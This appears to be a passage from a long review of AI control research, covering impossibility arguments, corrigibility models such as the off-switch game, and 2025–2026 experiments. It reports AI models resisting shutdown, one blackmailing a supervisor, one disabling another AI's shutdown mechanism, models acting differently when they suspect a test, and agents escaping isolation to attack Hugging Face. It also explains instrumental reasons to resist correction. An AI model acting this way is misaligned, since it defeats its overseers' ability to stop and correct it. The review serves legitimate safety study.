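Yampolskiy tries to prove that complete control is incompatible with safety under each of his four types of control, which run from explicit to delegated. For explicit control, he imagines giving a literal-minded AI the order "Disobey!" The AI can obey the order only by disobeying it, and if it disobeys, it has done as it was told, so he concludes that it is uncontrolled either way. He took the idea from the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor refute.

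The paradox shows that no system can carry out every order somebody could type, which is also true of soldiers. Suppose an AI reported paradoxical orders such as "Disobey!" as meaningless and carried out all the others, including an order to stop, which isn't paradoxical. Its makers would still get everything they could want from giving orders, because "Disobey!" on its own doesn't describe a result anyone could be hoping for.

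Yampolskiy's argument about delegated control is more substantial. Yudkowsky once proposed that an AI should carry out what people would wish if they knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy objects that these improved people would not be us, so the AI would be serving strangers. He adds that a superintelligent adviser must have values different from ours, or it would be useless. But an adviser that shares our values can still be useful because it knows more, just as a doctor can help a patient when both want the patient to live.

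Yampolskiy treats the two remaining types, implicit and aligned control, as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control. When von Wendt and Ellen summarised his paper on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that Yampolskiy had examined two extremes and not supported the claim that nothing between them could work. The objection is fair, because a compromise that offers no guarantee may still succeed.

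### Limits from other fields

Yampolskiy also surveys impossibility results from other disciplines. He applies the rule that a problem is unsolvable if solving it requires solving another problem known to be unsolvable. The rule is sound, but he has to show that controlling an AI requires solving the other problem in full.

Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other changing systems, shows why it matters whether control has to be perfect. Yampolskiy quotes the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby on regulators that detect a disturbance only through the error it causes. A thermostat, for example, detects colder weather only when the room gets colder. If it kept the temperature perfectly constant, it would have no signal to turn on the heating. Perfect regulation of this kind is therefore impossible, but thermostats still keep houses comfortable because people can tolerate small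 changes in temperature.

The survey also argues that nobody could control every advanced AI in the world. Even if a laboratory built a system and proved it safe, someone could copy it, remove the safety features and release the result. No design of the original would prevent this. But this argument is about controlling other people, and it does not show that the laboratory couldn't control its own system.

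### Haider's five constraints

Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* combines several of these arguments into a case against "complete control", meaning the ability to predict everything an AI will do and to ensure that it meets safety requirements in all possible scenarios.

| Constraint | What Haider bases it on | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Incompleteness | The order to disobey, by analogy with Gödel | No system can carry out a self-contradictory order |
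| Indeterminacy | Philosophical doubts that any code can capture morality | At most, written rules will miss some cases |
| Incorrigibility | Models and simulations of systems that avoid shutdown | Some designs resist correction |
| Unverifiability | Löb's theorem | A system cannot prove in general that its own reasoning is sound |
| Incomputability | The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues | No procedure identifies harm in every program |

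Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's, is the only new mathematics in the list. Haider illustrates it with an AI called Deep Thought 1.0, which acts only when it can prove that the consequences will be good. Its plan is to build a more powerful Deep Thought 2.0 that follows the same policy. To approve the plan, it has to trust whatever its successor will prove. But a consistent system can't, in general, prove that everything it proves is true, so it can't prove this about a successor whose reasoning is the same or stronger. This is a real obstacle for a machine that requires proof and must trust its successor without limit. Deep Thought 1.0 could still approve a successor that relied on weaker axioms, or one whose particular actions it could check.

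Complete control, as defined, is also more than safety requires. Nobody can predict every move of a chess program that plays better than any human, but a simple rule-checker can ensure that all its moves are legal. The analogy is imperfect because harm has no exact rules like those of chess. Still, it shows that people can limit a system without being able to predict what it will do within that limit.

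Haider concludes that makers should stop pursuing complete control and instead put their resources into monitoring, human oversight and the early detection of unexpected behaviour, accepting a small error rate. Alfonseca and colleagues likewise say that approximate checks would, at best, leave an error rate that is arbitrarily small but above zero. Yampolskiy cites many of the same results but concludes that "safer" AI isn't good enough when humanity's survival is at stake. The theorems can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how much risk people should accept.

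### An argument from definitions

Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, tries to prove without any theory of computation that a superintelligence cannot be controlled. The core of his ten-step argument is that a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human, and that anyone who limits what it can do must be at least as intelligent as it is. A human who limited one would therefore be at least as intelligent as a being more intelligent than every human, which is a contradiction.

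The argument is valid, and whether it succeeds depends almost entirely on the second premise. Rudnick raises a counterexample to the general idea behind that premise. A parasitic fungus is less intelligent than an ant, but it can take over the ant's muscles and make it climb a plant and bite down on a leaf, where the fungus can spread. Rudnick answers that his premise is only about superintelligences, though he admits that he doesn't know why they should be different. He suggests that limits may become impossible to impose above some threshold of intelligence.

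He supports the suggestion with an analogy to chess. Nobody can beat AlphaZero in a fair game, though a person might win with days to prepare each move or with help from a stronger computer. In the contest for control, he says, the only rules are the laws of physics, so intelligence alone decides the result. But the laws of physics allow both advantages. The makers of a superintelligence can prepare for years, use other machines, and design their opponent before the contest starts.

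Rudnick considers whether makers could give an AI a goal while it is still no cleverer than they are, which it might then keep as it grew. He calls this insignificant control, because a significant limit must last as long as the superintelligence does, and this one lasts only while the machine wants it to. He adds that even a stable goal might change if a cosmic ray flipped a bit in the machine's memory. But Rudnick allows that a still greater intelligence could control a superintelligence, and a cosmic ray could disrupt its controls too, so his own example fails this standard. His objection now depends on demanding a guarantee that nothing will ever go wrong, rather than on the definition of superintelligence.

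### Perpetual safety

Yampolskiy asks for the same guarantee when he compares lasting control to perpetual motion. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* (2024), he said that controlling superintelligence would take a "perpetual safety machine" and that people would have to write the most complex software ever, get it right on the first try, and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he repeated the comparison and called for a permanent ban, saying that a pause would not be enough.

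Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break the 2024 argument into its premises. They judged that one of its unstated premises is that nobody has ever kept a complex software system free of bugs indefinitely. That seems true, but most bugs don't kill anyone. A perpetual motion machine is impossible because it would violate conservation of energy, but no comparable law rules out many years without a catastrophe. The relevant question is how likely an unrecoverable failure is each year, and how that likelihood changes over time.

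The chance of getting through several years is the product of the chances of getting through each one. The table shows four invented cases.

| Chance of catastrophe each year | Survival after 10 years | Survival after 100 years | Survival for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, constant | 99% | 90% | 0; falls to half after about 693 years |
| 1% at first, halving every year | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 97% | 95% | 0; falls to half after about 10<sup>30</sup> years |
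| 0.1% at first, doubling every year | 28% | 0 | 0; certain catastrophe by the eleventh year |

If no single year is certain to bring catastrophe, the chance of surviving for ever is above zero exactly when the yearly risks add up to a finite total. In the second row they add up to 2% (1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on), so the chance of surviving for ever is about 98%, even though every year carries some risk. In the third row the risks keep shrinking but their total grows without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain. However, the universe is only about 10<sup>10</sup> years old, and few people would refuse a technology because of what might happen in 10<sup>30</sup> years.

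Yampolskiy is right if the yearly risk stays constant or rises, but he may be wrong if it falls quickly. He expects systems to keep improving, modifying themselves and meeting hostile people, any of which could raise the risk. The forum post *designing for perpetual control* adds that a machine that never stops learning keeps moving into new states, and perhaps only a tiny fraction of the paths open to it are safe. But a successor that aimed to stay safe might become better at finding its own faults, and then most of the danger would come early. That early danger might still be very large. If the risk began at 50% and halved every year, the chance of surviving for ever would be only 29%. Nobody has measured the initial risk from a superintelligence or how it would change over time.

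Koçak and colleagues found much the same disagreement between Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who considers the risks manageable. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they differ over, for example, how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from failures.

Requiring permanent safety would also count against Yampolskiy's own remedy, a permanent ban. If the chance of someone breaking the ban were 0.1% each year, it would be as likely as not to fail within 693 years. A ban could still be justified, but this is a reason to compare the risks of building and not building over the same period, instead of requiring only one of them to be safe for ever.

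### What the theorems rule out

In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky says that one version of a real impossibility proof would show that an AI could not modify itself many times while its makers knew that its aims were stable and that the total chance of failure remained low. None of the arguments above shows this, so premise 1 remains unproved in its strong sense. In its weak sense, it rests only on the fact that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, which doesn't depend on the theorems.

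The theorems themselves rule out the following:

- a procedure that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and always reports correctly whether harm will follow
- a gatekeeper that stops every harmful program and lets every harmless one run
- a procedure that decides, for every self-modifying system, whether its next rewrite will keep it safe
- a procedure that would eventually confirm every safety claim, stated in basic logic, that holds for all finite machines
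- a consistent formal system, strong enough for arithmetic, that proves that everything it proves is true

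## Could people keep a more capable system open to correction?

The theorems leave open whether makers could keep one particular successor under control. If they had given it the wrong aim, the most helpful kind of control would be the ability to correct it, which requires a system that doesn't resist being stopped or changed. Researchers have studied this mainly through small mathematical models in which a system decides whether to respect an off switch. Others ask whether people could correct a system far faster than themselves even if it didn't resist.

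### Why a system would resist being switched off

Suppose a laboratory gives a system the goal of ending malaria in one country. The system estimates a 90% chance of success if it keeps running and a 20% chance if somebody switches it off and leaves the job to others. If it chooses whatever makes success most likely, it will prefer to keep running even if it has no fear of death, and anyone trying to switch it off will be an obstacle. The same would be true if its goal were to earn money or prove theorems, since a system that is off can do little about either. Staying on is an instrumental goal, meaning one that helps a system reach some other goal. Keeping its original goal is another, because a system rewritten to work on clean water instead would do less about malaria.

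The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out this reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved a version of it for a class of simple decision problems. Suppose a system can reach only one final outcome if it switches off, but any of three others if it stays on. If the four outcomes have random values, the best one will be among those three 75% of the time, so most goals favour staying on.

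However, engineers don't choose goals at random, and some goals give a system no reason to resist correction. A system whose only goal is to answer the current question well has no reason to prevent people from changing it afterward. The incentive to resist is strongest in systems that pursue long projects, and a successor would have to be such a system to end malaria.

A system's resistance could also go well beyond guarding its off switch. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a misaligned system has a reason to take military and other power from people, because they could use it to disable the system. Aguirre compares such systems to corporations in *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) A corporation whose goal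 is profit often acquires political power because it can use that power to weaken regulations.

### What a corrigible system has to do

Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) set out criteria for a system without this tendency in *Corrigibility*. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt quote them in *Human Control*. A corrigible system does at least the following:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
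2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates other systems, which must be corrigible too.

Most of the list concerns what the system does before anyone tries to stop it. A system that always stopped when asked would still fail if it lied to its programmers so that they never asked.

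The obvious design gives the system one goal for normal work and another for shutting down when somebody presses a button, but the system then has a reason to interfere with the button if the two rewards differ. If it expects 10 points from normal work and 0 from shutting down, it gains by preventing the press. If the programmers raise the reward for shutting down to 20, it gains by causing the press, perhaps by frightening them. Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, sets the two rewards equal. When the programmers press the button, the system receives whatever it expected to gain from carrying on, here 10 points, so it has nothing to gain from influencing them.

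This solves one problem but creates others, which Soares and colleagues identified themselves. Because pressing the button makes no difference to its score, the system plans as though nobody will ever press it. It has no reason to maintain a wire that only matters during shutdown, or to check that the programmers have their facts right. Suppose the malaria system can install helper programs on clinic computers, and the programs run 1% faster without a stop command. It will leave the command out, and its programmers will no longer be able to stop the work, even though the system never resisted them.

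A later version, causal indifference, makes the system prepare both for its stop button being pressed and for it not being pressed, while ignoring any effect its own actions have on which happens. The malaria system would give its helpers a stop command, because it would need one in half the situations it was planning for. It would still have no incentive to tell its programmers that the field trials are harming people. In 2023 Carey and Everitt wrote that nobody had devised an algorithm that gives a system reason to accept correction across plausible toy examples, let alone in the real world.

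### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues (2017) asked whether a system's uncertainty about what people want could give it a reason to defer to them. In *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot considers an action on behalf of a human. The human knows what the action is worth to her, but the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to get her what she wants, so it compares the options by their expected value to her.

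Say the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that switching off is worth 0. If the human never makes a mistake, the robot calculates as follows:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the human blocks the action when it would make her worse off by 10. The robot learns something when she presses the switch, so it has a reason to leave the switch working.

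Real people make mistakes. If the human errs at rate *e*, she allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e*, or 6 − 10*e*. For deferring to be worth more than acting, *e* must be below 0.4.

The same calculation works for any probability *p* that the action is good. Acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1) and deferring is worth 10(*p* − *e*), so deferring is better whenever the human's error rate, *e*, is lower than the probability that the robot's proposal is bad, 1 − *p*.

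| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless human | Deferring beats acting while human error is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never |

A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by deferring to a faultless human, and loses by deferring to anyone else. But the table assumes that a bad action does as much harm as a good one does good. If the robot has a 99% chance of gaining 10 and a 1% chance of losing 500, acting has an expected value of 4.9, and deferring is better as long as the human errs less than about a third of the time. A very confident robot can therefore still have good reason to defer, provided it takes the small chance of a large loss into account.

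The obvious objection is that a system that learns people's values by watching them will gradually lose its uncertainty, which moves it down the table. A superintelligence might learn very quickly. It would also estimate the human error rate for itself, and might reasonably conclude that people are wrong far more often than it is. The website Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

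Defenders of the approach can reply that a system no longer needs an off switch if it is certain about what people want because it has learned it. If someone presses the switch by mistake, people are better off when the system ignores it. Defenders can also reply that the system may never become certain, because people's wishes change and new situations raise questions nobody has considered.

But this reply assumes that the system has learned what people truly value. A learning system starts with a range of hypotheses, and evidence can only shift its confidence among them. Suppose the designers of the malaria system let it consider that people might care about deaths, illness or cost, but forgot about consent. The system would then interpret villagers' refusal of an injection as a mistake about their own health. The more refusals it sees, the more error-prone it judges people to be, and the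 less reason it has to defer to them. Carey and Everitt report that systems of this type may ignore instructions if they start with inaccurate beliefs about human values, or if the human is not very rational. Doubt therefore makes a system defer on the questions its makers thought to leave open, but they would most need an off switch for the questions they missed.

### Preferences with gaps

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley also considered a shutdown button. He wanted a system that shuts down when somebody presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved three theorems showing that systems satisfying some innocent-looking conditions will often fail to meet these requirements.

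One of the conditions is completeness, which means that for any two outcomes the system either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose the malaria system is indifferent between shutting down today with 3 clinics open and running for a year and opening 50. It has no reason to press the shutdown button or to stop anyone else from pressing it. Now suppose it could have 4 clinics open today. Any competent system prefers 4 clinics to 3, so it must also prefer shutting down today with 4 to running for a year and opening 50, which gives it a reason to get itself switched off. If it could have only 2 open today, it would have a reason to stop anyone pressing the button. Almost any change in circumstances would end the system's indifference.

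Thornley's theorems extend this reasoning by showing that a system discriminating enough to be useful will often have preferences about the shutdown button, and will often act on them. A more patient system, meaning one willing to give up more now for later gains, will also give up more to influence the button. Long projects require patience, so a successor suited to them would be harder to switch off.

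His solution is to give up completeness. The system would prefer one outcome to another only when it runs for the same length of time in both. Having no preference differs from being indifferent. Somebody choosing between careers in law and music may have no preference, and still have none after hearing that the law firm pays £100 a year more. In the same way, a fourth clinic today would not make the system prefer an early shutdown.

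Thornley adds a rule for choices under uncertainty. The system must reject an option if another option is better for at least one run length and no worse for any other. In the invented case below, the system can leave the button alone or spend part of its budget blocking it.

| Option | Clinics if it runs for one month | Clinics if it runs for a year | Chance of running for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
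| Leave the button alone | 3 | 50 | 50% |
| Block the button | 2 | 48 | 99% |

A system that maximised the expected number of clinics would block the button, because that raises the average from 26.5 to about 47.5. Thornley's system, which ignores the last column, leaves the button alone because blocking it gives fewer clinics whether the system runs for a month or a year.

The rule works only if blocking the button always uses up something the system could have spent on its work. Engineers would also have to train a system to have these preferences. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents to move around small grids. They reduced the reward when an agent kept choosing runs of the same length, and the agents learned to vary the length while still doing well at each length. That is encouraging, but a superintelligence,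 unlike these agents, might be able to rewrite its own preferences to fill in the gaps.

### An informed person at the switch

A system that never interferes with the button is not much use to an overseer who doesn't know when to press it. Carey and Everitt therefore include the person in their definition. In their example, a company has trained a chatbot to maximise the time people spend talking to it. The chatbot decides how to steer the conversation, the user decides whether to end it, and the chatbot decides whether to comply or open a new chat window. They call a system shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

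- **Obedience.** When the person asks it to shut down, it does, along with any other systems it has set to work.
- **Vigilance.** The system ensures that the person asks for shutdown whenever, on the information she has, carrying on would be worse for her than stopping.
- **Caution.** Shutting it down leaves her no worse off, on average, than a neutral starting point.

Carey and Everitt prove that, on average, such a system benefits the person or at least does her no harm. Whenever carrying on would be worse for her than stopping, a vigilant person asks the system to stop, and an obedient system does. Otherwise, she does at least as well as she would if it stopped. So overall she does no worse than if it had stopped every time, and caution ensures that stopping every time would not have hurt her. Caution also rules out a system that makes itself indispensable to avoid being shut down.

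They also formalise the idea that a person is in control only if she could change her mind. They call a system non-obstructive if running it would be at least as good for her as shutting it down, even if her values and behaviour had been different. They prove that a system is non-obstructive under every change that leaves the person vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

This gives a precise sense in which correction offers something that alignment doesn't. The chatbot could manipulate a user into asking for the opposite of what she wants, then do the opposite of what she asks. It would stop exactly when stopping is best for her, so by her actual values it would behave well. But if she had cared instead about having her instructions followed, she would have been better off without it. An aligned system of this kind is good for her only as long as it is right about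 her values.

Carey and Everitt acknowledge that the conditions are severe. The proof that such a system keeps the person in control assumes that she is certain to be vigilant. They offer an algorithm that makes a system pursue its task only in ways that meet all three conditions, but to run it exactly the makers would need a full account of what the person values. Makers who had that account could build a system to pursue those values, and would have much less need for an off switch. The definition also allows some manipulation. A system that cures cancer could meet it while manipulating its overseer into giving it more computing power, because a vigilant person would still want to keep the system running.

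Even shutting down is hard to define for a capable system. Disconnecting it suddenly could be dangerous if it ran an electricity network, and pointless if it had already passed its work to others. Carey and Everitt suggest that the system should ideally stop influencing the world and hand control back responsibly.

Makers can ask a system to be honest and explain its plans, but oversight also depends on whether people can understand the explanation in time to correct the system.

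### The slow chief executive

Aguirre imagines a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth the speed of her company, so a company year passes in about a week of her time. In Jack Clark's retelling in Import AI, the employees mean well, but the company can't operate in real time if every decision has to go through her. They find ways to bypass her, and the company gradually takes over her authority.

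The story illustrates one of Aguirre's three arguments in *Control Inversion*. He argues that people could not keep meaningful control, with its five properties, because control is adversarial, the two sides are too unequal even when they agree, and society is developing AI in conditions that undermine control.

The adversarial argument is that people would be trying to restrain a system faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and their constraints would eventually fail. This follows if the system has the usual instrumental reasons to resist. A corrigible system would not be an adversary, and in Keep the Future Human Aguirre grants that complete obedience is conceivable. But he says nobody knows how to achieve it, because engineers can reward a system for behaving as if it cares about people without making it care. He compares such a system to a psychopath who knows how others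 expect him to behave.

Aguirre's argument from inequality applies even to a perfectly aligned system. In *AI: Autonomous or controllable? Pick one* (2025), an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, he imagines that he runs a thousand times faster than his interviewer and wants to be a good employee. He has been told to invent a fusion reactor and wants to ask whether it should produce 10 gigawatts or 100, but if his employer takes one minute to reply, he experiences a wait of almost seventeen hours. He says he would probably just decide for himself. After thousands of such choices, his employer would have had little part in the reactor's design.

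The third argument is about the people building the systems. Companies and countries are racing one another, employers save money by delegating more to AI, and AI systems may be able to spread on their own. Aguirre thinks these pressures would weaken safeguards that might otherwise have worked. In a competitive market, a chief executive whose AI adviser is repeatedly right may end up only approving its recommendations.

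Speed alone doesn't take control away, because a fast system can wait for its overseer. Aguirre says in the same interview that a system which has to keep coming back for feedback runs at its overseer's speed. If the slow chief executive could freeze the company every evening, she would lose a great deal of money but keep her authority. His example shows that close supervision wastes most of the benefit of a fast system. Whether people would accept that waste depends on the competitive pressures he describes, so the speed argument is much weaker for a single careful project with no rivals.

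Differences in complexity and depth of thought are harder to deal with, since waiting gives an overseer more time but doesn't make her cleverer. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer explores the problem through imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants. He assumes the humans do what they are supposed to, and asks whether the ants could give them sensible instructions.

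In one memoir, the ants' human servants may take only actions that ants can recognise. When a fungus strikes, they lead infected ants away from the colony, but they may not use an antifungal treatment because ants couldn't understand it. Many colonies collapse. In another memoir, the humans may act freely and get their satisfaction from killing anteaters. They set up vast anteater farms so that they can release the animals beside the colonies and spear them. The ants never find out, and nobody could explain it to them because they have no concept of a farm.

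An overseer of a superintelligence might face the same choice. If she vetoed every plan she couldn't follow, she would give up something like the antifungal. If she approved such plans because the system seemed trustworthy, she would have no way to spot something like the farms. The system might try to work out what people would want if they understood more. In a later memoir, a council of humans does this for the ants. Its members disagree about the method and end up sending ants into space at close to the speed of light.

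Conitzer allows that people who work on alignment may have a smaller gap in mind than the one between humans and ants. Unlike ants, people can also ask questions, demand simpler explanations and try a treatment in one village before using it in a thousand. No one knows how much these measures would help because, as Reed reports from an interview with the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, experiments on the most advanced existing models can only approximate superintelligence with less capable systems.

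Aguirre's *Control Inversion* concedes that control might be possible in principle through formally verified systems, if their developers took extreme care and expanded the systems' capability gradually. He adds that this would require an almost complete reversal of current priorities and practices. His concession is consistent with the theorems about computation, which leave makers free to choose programs that are easy to prove things about. Makers who accept his argument therefore have a reason not to build a superintelligence in the present way, but they may still have a reason to work on verification and build one much later.

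### Limiting access instead of intelligence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this picture gives intelligence too large a role. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish a system's capability from its power, or ability to change the world around it. A chess program can outplay every human and still have no power beyond the board. They also argue that people shouldn't compare a future AI with unaided humans, because people have always extended their abilities with technology and will have AI tools of their own.

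Narayanan and Kapoor think the task is to stop AI systems from acquiring too much power, and that there are many ways to do this without a person approving every step. Organisations can audit and monitor systems. Engineers can install fail-safes and circuit breakers, and can give each program only the permissions it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a growing share of human work. They think businesses will have a reason to supervise it well, because poorly controlled systems would make too many errors to be worth using. They also expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt.

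This helps with the problem of the slow chief executive, since real executives don't watch every transaction either. They set spending limits and require two signatures on large payments, and these controls work at the company's speed, even while the executive is asleep. But such measures were designed for human employees. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone will build an AI so capable that ordinary safeguards would be useless against it. Much of their disagreement with Aguirre is therefore about whether such a successor will exist, and their reasons for confidence are weaker if we assume it will.

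In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and also applies it to superintelligence. He uses "control" to mean the set of actions a system can take, called "access" here to distinguish it from the makers' control over the system. He proposes the formula IKC + KC + C for a system's impact, where intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and access (C) each range from 0 to 1. The first term covers discoveries, the second covers following known procedures, and the third covers what a system can do through authority alone, like a ruler of ordinary ability who inherits an army.

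A superintelligence with I = 1, K = 0.5 and C = 0.1 has an impact of 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.1, or 0.2. Halving its intelligence lowers the impact only to 0.175, while halving its access lowers it to 0.1. The formula guarantees this result because C appears in every term, so the calculation isn't independent evidence for restricting access. Luuk presents the formula as an assumption with plausible motivations. One is that a brilliant mind can't get far without evidence. Archimedes could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked the mathematics and observations that Einstein inherited.

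Luuk also ran a simulation in which agents improve their abilities by testing hypotheses. An agent's intelligence is the probability that it picks the best hypothesis instead of choosing at random. Each test takes the same time however intelligent the agent is, so an agent with intelligence 0.9 can be at most nine times as fast as one with 0.1. When physical experiments took a hundred times as long as digital ones, even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish, compared with 9.4 for digital experiments.

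When he then added ten steps that required outside authorisation, the more intelligent agent's advantage in the digital case fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. It had been wasting very little time on bad hypotheses, so waiting for permission took up a much larger share of its schedule. The fast company would be delayed in the same way if it needed authorisation from its slow chief executive.

The limits on the clever agent come largely from the design of the simulation. All the agents choose from the same hypotheses, so a superintelligence can't think of one that everyone else would have missed, or devise one experiment that replaces ten. Because the authorisation steps always hold, the simulation measures how much they delay a system that respects them, but doesn't measure how easily a system could get round them. Luuk says that it is not an empirical model of deployed AI.

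He concedes that in purely digital settings, such as automatic money transfers, a system can test ideas and gain access too quickly for anyone to respond. He recommends adding physical barriers there, such as keys that two people have to turn. He also concedes that if every complex system contains a flaw leading to critical authority, and a superintelligence will find it, then restricting access is ultimately futile and only alignment remains. He replies that the superintelligence would have to find the flaw, get the information and access needed to exploit it, and act before anyone took countermeasures. Whether it could do all this depends on the system it was attacking. This reply is fair, but the defenders would have to be right about every system the superintelligence could reach.

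Luuk and Aguirre agree that commercial pressure would gradually weaken such barriers. Customers want systems that can do more, and every approval step takes time, so businesses have a constant incentive to remove those steps.

A successor can still be useful when its access is restricted. Vinge thought that masters who ignored their prisoner's advice would gain nothing from keeping him. A health ministry could use the malaria system's advice by letting it propose drugs while the ministry ran the trials. The ministry would get new drugs no faster than human trials allowed, and it would have to reject any plan it couldn't test.

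## What do the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show about control?

Developers already train AI systems to accept correction, and they restrict what those systems can access. In 2025 researchers tested this training by telling models that they were about to be shut down. In 2026 the restrictions failed at both OpenAI and Anthropic. During security tests, AI agents, which carry out a series of actions such as writing and running programs with little supervision, broke into other organisations' computers. These are the most capable systems available to study, but none was a superintelligence, so the evidence bears only indirectly on premise 1, that makers could not control a successor.

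### Would the models accept shutdown?

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes an experiment that Anthropic published with its Claude 4 models. The model could read invented company emails, which revealed that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, ran a larger test on thirteen models. Each model worked through a list of maths problems, using a command to call up the next one. Partway through, it received a warning that the next use of the command would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered further problems. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

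The researchers had asked the models to finish the problems and had given them no reason to think shutdown was important. When the researchers added an instruction to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when they told it to accept shutdown even if that interrupted its work, and to 2% when they said this instruction took priority over all others.

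Google DeepMind researchers suspected that the models were confused about which instruction to follow. Their paper *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version of the instructions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model triggered the shutdown at once, without pausing to save its answers, so the rates aren't comparable with Palisade's.

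| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Finish the problems, with no advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and you must comply | 84% |
| Accepting shutdown matters more than any other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you after you are wiped | 100% |
| Finish the problems, with shutdown only afterwards | 100% |

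OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs under each of the last three conditions. When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, its written reasoning referred to a need to finish the task or save its progress. The researchers concluded that conflicting instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive, which should have been strongest when the model faced being wiped. They don't claim that their wording would work everywhere. Even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which could mean many failures in a widely used system.

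A reader of the post objected that this was the wrong thing to explain, because the models had treated shutdown as an obstacle to their task, as the theory predicts. An explicit order outweighed that reasoning, but developers can't write an order in advance against every harmful shortcut. One of the researchers replied that the test gave no evidence of a general tendency to stay running, which is much stronger than avoiding a particular interruption to a particular task.

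The theory doesn't require a wish to survive. Still, the experiment gives some hope that AI systems can be corrected, because a clear order to accept shutdown took priority over finishing the task. But the makers of a successor would have to think of the right order beforehand, and the successor would have to keep giving it priority as it became more capable.

Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments by Dawn Song's team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which a model had the chance to interfere with another AI system's shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when its earlier interactions with the other system had gone well. Google DeepMind researchers had found that sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing when prompts didn't stress the importance of a goal, but Song said her team's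 prompts contained no such language. Conflicting instructions don't obviously explain the result, and neither does self-preservation, since the model's own survival wasn't at stake.

Thorstad doubts that the Palisade results are much evidence about catastrophic shutdown failures. Nothing the models were doing could have caused serious harm, and the researchers studied a single task. Most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4, and Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in the models it tested by giving clearer instructions. These are good reasons not to predict a superintelligence's behaviour from such tests, but they apply equally to the reassuring results. A model that allows shutdown when it would lose some maths answers may still resist when it would lose a project it has worked on for a year.

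The models may also have suspected that they were being tested. In a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply under the original instructions, its reasoning included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. With the advance warning, the proportion rose to 89%. If a system behaves differently when it suspects a test, its test results are a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere, so evidence from unstaged events is particularly valuable.

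### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of security exercises in which an agent has to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI later invited staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

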